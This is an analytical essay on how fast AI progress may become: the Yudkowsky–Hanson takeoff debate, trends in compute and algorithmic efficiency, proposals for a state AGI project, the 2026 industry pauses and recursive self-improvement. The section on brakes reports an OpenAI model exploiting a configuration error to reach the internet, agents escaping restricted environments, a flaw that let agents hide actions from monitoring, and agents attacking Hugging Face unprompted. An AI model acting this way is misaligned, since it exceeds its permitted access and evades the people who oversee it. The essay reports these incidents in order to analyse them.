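- Regulators can delay useful products for years. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would change little.
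- An AI that is only fairly sure of hiding its plans has a reason to wait, while one that is certain has a reason to act.
- A system can have nearly all the parts of its successor and almost none of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a reactor that didn't quite work.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what human evolution shows. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have had nothing like 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains in those abilities could have been easy to make. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they would soon make any gains that easy. This is a good reason not to base an AI forecast on the chimpanzee comparison. Yudkowsky still had a point that a fairly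 small change in design once opened up a very wide range of abilities. AI Impacts' study of technological jumps is compatible with both views, because it found that jumps do happen but didn't measure how common they are.

Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is very good at it. The first kind would already be speeding up research and changing the economy. The METR researchers estimate that AI development at Anthropic is now roughly twice as fast, mostly with AI's help. That fits the order Christiano expected, but it doesn't establish that the next steps will be gradual too.

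### When growth data can't decide

If Yudkowsky is right, economic output looks normal until the end. It also looks normal if AI remains an ordinary tool, so output data can hardly distinguish the two possibilities.

Suppose someone starts with equal confidence in three views: AI stays ordinary, growth speeds up gradually, or a catastrophe comes suddenly. Suppose also that ten more years of steady growth has a 90% chance on the first view, 45% on the second, and 90% on the third if the catastrophe hasn't happened by then. After ten such years, the probability of the gradual view falls from 33% to 20% and the other two each rise to 40%, so steady growth makes a sudden catastrophe look more likely. If the third view also included a one-in-four chance of catastrophe within those ten years, its probability would stay at 33%, because surviving them would be evidence against it.

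Whether this is an evasion depends on what else Yudkowsky is willing to predict. A theory can be right without showing up in every statistic. In June 1945, a physicist who predicted an atomic bomb within weeks would have been right, even though world output showed no sign of one. Yudkowsky also didn't invent the limit to rescue his theory from bad data, because he was already arguing in 2008 that growth curves leave out the mechanism he cares about. But if steady growth can't count against his theory, he can't use past growth to support it, and the evidence has to come from AI itself.

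He did give some ways to be wrong. In 2008 he listed outcomes that his analysis ruled out:

- A self-improving AI climbs to the level of a very clever person and then stops.
- Programmers push an AI smoothly past human level, and it never learns to redesign itself.
- Many specialised AIs improve together as a trading economy, with no single one pulling away.

This makes the theory testable in principle, but the first two outcomes can be observed only once AI has reached roughly human level, which by his own account could be too late. He also said that people would always be able to look back and find systems that foreshadowed the final one. That may be true, but someone who treats every smooth improvement as only a forerunner cannot learn from the years before the final system arrives.

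### Scoring the 2008 positions

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about matters that have since been partly settled. The second row of the table gives Hanson's view as described by Yudkowsky, who warned that his account might be unfair. Hanson's view on hardware dates from after their first exchange.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes first? | Copies of human brains | AI that people write | Yudkowsky was right |
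| Will AIs be general? | Many specialised systems | One system that can learn many jobs | Mostly Yudkowsky |
| Will hand-entered facts lead to AI? | A promising approach | Hopeless | Yudkowsky was right |
| How much hardware does AI need? | A great deal | Perhaps one desktop computer | Hanson was right |
| Can developers share improvements? | Yes, as designs converge | Only with great difficulty | Mostly Hanson |

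General-purpose models partly fit both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views. One model can write software, translate and answer legal questions, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But it learned to do so from a huge amount of human writing, and Hanson stressed that minds need a large store of accumulated knowledge. Almost all the leading models also use the same basic design, the transformer, so an idea that works in one laboratory often works in others.

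Yudkowsky's estimate for hardware, which he called a rough guess, was badly wrong as a forecast of how AI would develop, although someone may yet find a way to run a human-level mind on a desktop computer. Laboratories made progress by using vastly more computing power, in data centres that cost billions of dollars and depend on many suppliers. This makes the original picture of a small, unnoticed project overtaking the world much less plausible. Hanson had argued that if a takeover lasted two years and became visible after one, the world would have a year to stop it. Yudkowsky replied that people have kept secrets for two years before. Hiding a large data centre is harder than hiding a program, although a company can still conceal what its newest model can do.

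OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed close in capability, and a lead usually lasts for months. That fits Hanson's view, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI still needs people to help develop its successors, and Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens once it doesn't. If abilities double every six months, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If the doubling time fell to two weeks and the rival stayed three months behind, the leader would be about 90 times as capable.

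In 2008 Yudkowsky could imagine a small team making the decisive advance, and Hanson could imagine a broad market of developers. Computing now costs so much that only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models. That is far fewer developers than Hanson's argument assumed, but still more than one.

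## How much of today's AI progress rests on decisions?

The boards of the few companies that train the most capable AI models control much of what drives AI progress. How much they control depends on how much of that progress comes from growing budgets rather than from cheaper chips and better methods.

### Money, chips and methods

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. These figures are less certain for recent models because companies have disclosed little about their training since 2024.

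Compute grows because developers spend more and because each dollar buys more. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add up, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

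An earlier breakdown by Epoch AI gives a similar result. From 2018, chips became 1.41 times as fast each year, developers used 1.69 times as many, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Faster chips contributed a little over a quarter of the growth in training compute. Runs can't keep lengthening at that rate for much longer, because a three-month run would become a two-year run within five years.

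Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of this algorithmic efficiency. A common one is that it triples every year, but the estimates range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole training process. Multiplying compute by efficiency gives effective compute, which grows 15-fold a year if compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold. The time it takes to grow a thousandfold is:

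years = ln(1,000) / ln(yearly growth in compute × yearly growth in efficiency)

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Budgets keep growing (compute × 5) | Budgets stay flat (compute × 1.49) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.4 years | 8.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.8 years | 2.6 years |

If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year with flat budgets, the middle row would give 4.8 years instead of 4.6.

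The right-hand column is probably too optimistic, because the research that produces better methods also costs money. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and efficiency have both been tripling each year. If efficiency can grow no faster than effort, flat budgets would eventually slow efficiency growth too. If a third of a flat research budget pays for people and the rest for compute, and wages stay constant, effort would grow only about 1.3-fold a year, entirely because of cheaper chips. Once efficiency growth had slowed to that rate, a thousandfold rise in effective compute would take about ten years.

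Hardware progress is also less regular than a single yearly rate suggests. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### Budgets already committed

Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. The four companies' boards approved this spending, which is more than 2% of American GDP and at least five times the share spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Not all of it is for AI, and some of it is abroad.

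Training costs can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year while total capital spending grows by 77% a year. At those rates, a training run that cost 1% of capital spending now would cost all of it in less than seven years. Epoch AI thinks its trends will probably continue through 2030, which these rates allow, but the trends could not last much longer than that unless budgets grew faster.

Spending decisions take time to affect training. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. If every board stopped approving new ones in December 2026, those already under construction could keep opening until late 2028. Meta's Hyperion, for example, should have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest known centre by January 2028. A forecast for the next two years therefore depends mostly on decisions companies have already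 made, but one for 2032 depends on future decisions.

### Would a state project go faster?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would take charge of AGI development. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he expected officials to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He assumed that continued growth in spending, compute and efficiency would be enough to automate all cognitive work, and that this ability would be essential to military competition. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts these assumptions as plausible but denies that they make a government takeover inevitable.

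In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project for AGI its top recommendation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for government involvement on security grounds, claiming that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. That is a reason to guard the research better, but doing so could easily slow it down.

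When President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, his administration also compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is meant to speed up research with AI, not to build AGI. The Department of Energy is to connect federal supercomputers and scientific data, without pooling the companies' computers.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated what such pooling could achieve. They assumed yearly spending at the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project's peak (0.4%) or NASA's whole budget at the height of Apollo (0.8%), or $122 billion to $244 billion. By the end of 2027, the project could do a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. It would need the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and more electricity than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think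 the government could use emergency legislation to secure the power.

They also give reasons to doubt the estimate. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project but also cut off its supply of chips. Developers also prepare for a very large training run with a series of smaller ones, which take time no matter how much money is available.

The four companies' capital spending is now about three times the larger of Berg and Ho's budgets. A government could therefore add less with money than by pooling computers that rival companies now own and mostly use for other work. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would make the largest project four to five times as big, about the same increase as a year of growth at the current rate.

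Levin and Maas argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) that a crash programme could greatly shorten the wait for AGI once researchers have a clear roadmap. The Manhattan Project had a rough one, but Strategic Computing did not. AI developers now have only part of one, because they know how to make training runs larger and that larger runs have usually produced better models, but not whether larger runs will lead to a machine that can replace a scientist.

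### Brakes

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their statement warned that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole field deliberately, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Companies can nevertheless stop their own training at short notice. In September a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. It then had AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, and they found several ways out. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood Research separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems,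 including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that neither group had verified OpenAI's fixes.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His other reason was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents that nobody had asked to attack it. He proposed three steps:

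- Every leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wants to control the speed of AI development, not whether advanced AI is built, and he stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Elon Musk, one of the supporters, said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

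The American and Chinese responses were hostile. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. On 29 September the American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Two months later there were still no new laws or real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

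Anthropic then announced a delay of its own. In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei said that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had caused the delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) explains that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers to safety work but continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the lost time.

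Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see the training start. It also points out that Anthropic kept releasing models in September and November. But it concedes that the delay is probably real, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He instead asked Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks this delay is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown would have to be international.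 David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as a way for large companies to burden smaller rivals.

Both pauses were short enough for the company to keep up with its competitors. Amodei described six weeks as very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead can wait six weeks and still lead, but it would fall behind if it waited a year. This fits Allan Dafoe's view that people make real choices about technology, but competition limits which choices they can sustain. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei had made a similar point in January, when he wrote that AI was such a "glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very difficult to impose any restraint.

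The voluntary pauses of 2026 are weak evidence about what governments could do. No government tried to impose a binding limit that year, which shows that they were unwilling to but doesn't show that a limit would have failed.

### Looking for the pauses in the data

Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. A December 2025 copy of its *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard put growth since the start of 2024 at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% range of 13 to 18.

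The rise to 167 does not mean that the pauses had no effect. Astra came out before OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay, and both companies had trained their current models even earlier. The pauses were also too short to change the index noticeably. At 16 points a year, it rises half a point in 11 days and 1.8 points in six weeks. That rate is based on only two scores, and if each were wrong by one point, the true rate could be anywhere from 14 to 18 points a year. And because the index follows the best model from any company, it can keep rising while one company waits.

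Flat budgets would be much easier to detect. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. At that rate, 15-fold yearly growth should add about 18 points a year, somewhat more than the index has gained. If budgets stopped growing and efficiency still tripled each year, the yearly gain would fall to about 10 points. The gap would reach 16 points within two years, although data centres already under construction would delay the slowdown.

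The index also shows a change that nobody could have predicted from budgets. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year, less than half as fast as the best models have since that release. OpenAI chose to pursue the method but could not guarantee that it would work so well.

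### When AI does the research

Decisions about budgets and staff would matter less if AI could keep improving without more of either. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and people still supervised the work. The company also found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. That doesn't necessarily contradict the METR researchers' later, very rough estimate of a doubling, since the true increase could easily be a little less than twofold.

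Faster progress isn't the same as progress that sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. They follow a single improvement around the loop:

1. Algorithms become 1% more efficient, which adds 0.065 points to the capabilities index.
2. If each point makes research 15% more productive, 0.065 points make it about 1% more productive.
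3. Research that is 1% more productive eventually makes algorithms another 1% more efficient.

At 15% a point, each improvement leads to another of the same size, and above 15%, progress accelerates by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since companies introduced coding agents. At that rate, an initial gain of 1% eventually grows to about 2.4%. On this estimate, AI more than doubles the eventual effect of human research, but progress still depends on that research. Cunningham and colleagues add that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

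Their calculation is very rough, and its third step assumes that efficiency and research effort have grown equally fast. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year and effort only threefold, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop is already self-sustaining. But effort may have grown more than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If total effort had also grown tenfold a year, the threshold would be back at 15%.

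The 9% estimate relies on reports from the companies' own engineers. It implies that research became four times as productive over 16 points, which is about a year of progress. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of that size for one of its 2026 models, but technical workers whom METR surveyed reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over 16 points would mean about 4% a point, far below the threshold.

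A self-sustaining loop could also stall. AI is better at some parts of research than others, particularly those where a computer can check the result, and improvements there can reach a limit. A program that already runs at half its maximum possible speed, for example, can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, which end when the parts that AI can't improve hold back the rest. AI might also become much better at writing efficient training code without becoming much more useful in the wider economy.

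Companies can strengthen each other's loops. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which the whole field can become self-amplifying when no single company is, if improvements spread between them. Suppose a 1% gain at any of three companies leads to another 0.5% there and 0.3% at each of the other two. No company could sustain an acceleration alone, but the three together could, because the total of 1.1% is larger than the original gain. If one company stopped, the total would fall to 0.8% and the acceleration would die out. A single company's decision could then matter far more than its share of the research suggests. The model also implies that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, so a company might not know when its decision mattered most.

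Feedback also requires computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity, because companies got more work out of each chip. The supply of AI agents to do research can therefore grow faster than the supply of chips, but people still decide how many chips to buy and what the agents may do with them. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a more advanced model before using it to make future models more capable, though it exempts safety work and decides for itself what counts as safety work.

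A company that stops alone will fall further behind as the feedback gets stronger. If AI doubled the recent pace, a six-week pause would set the company back 3.7 points instead of 1.8, and a rival that kept its agents working could use the difference to pull further ahead.
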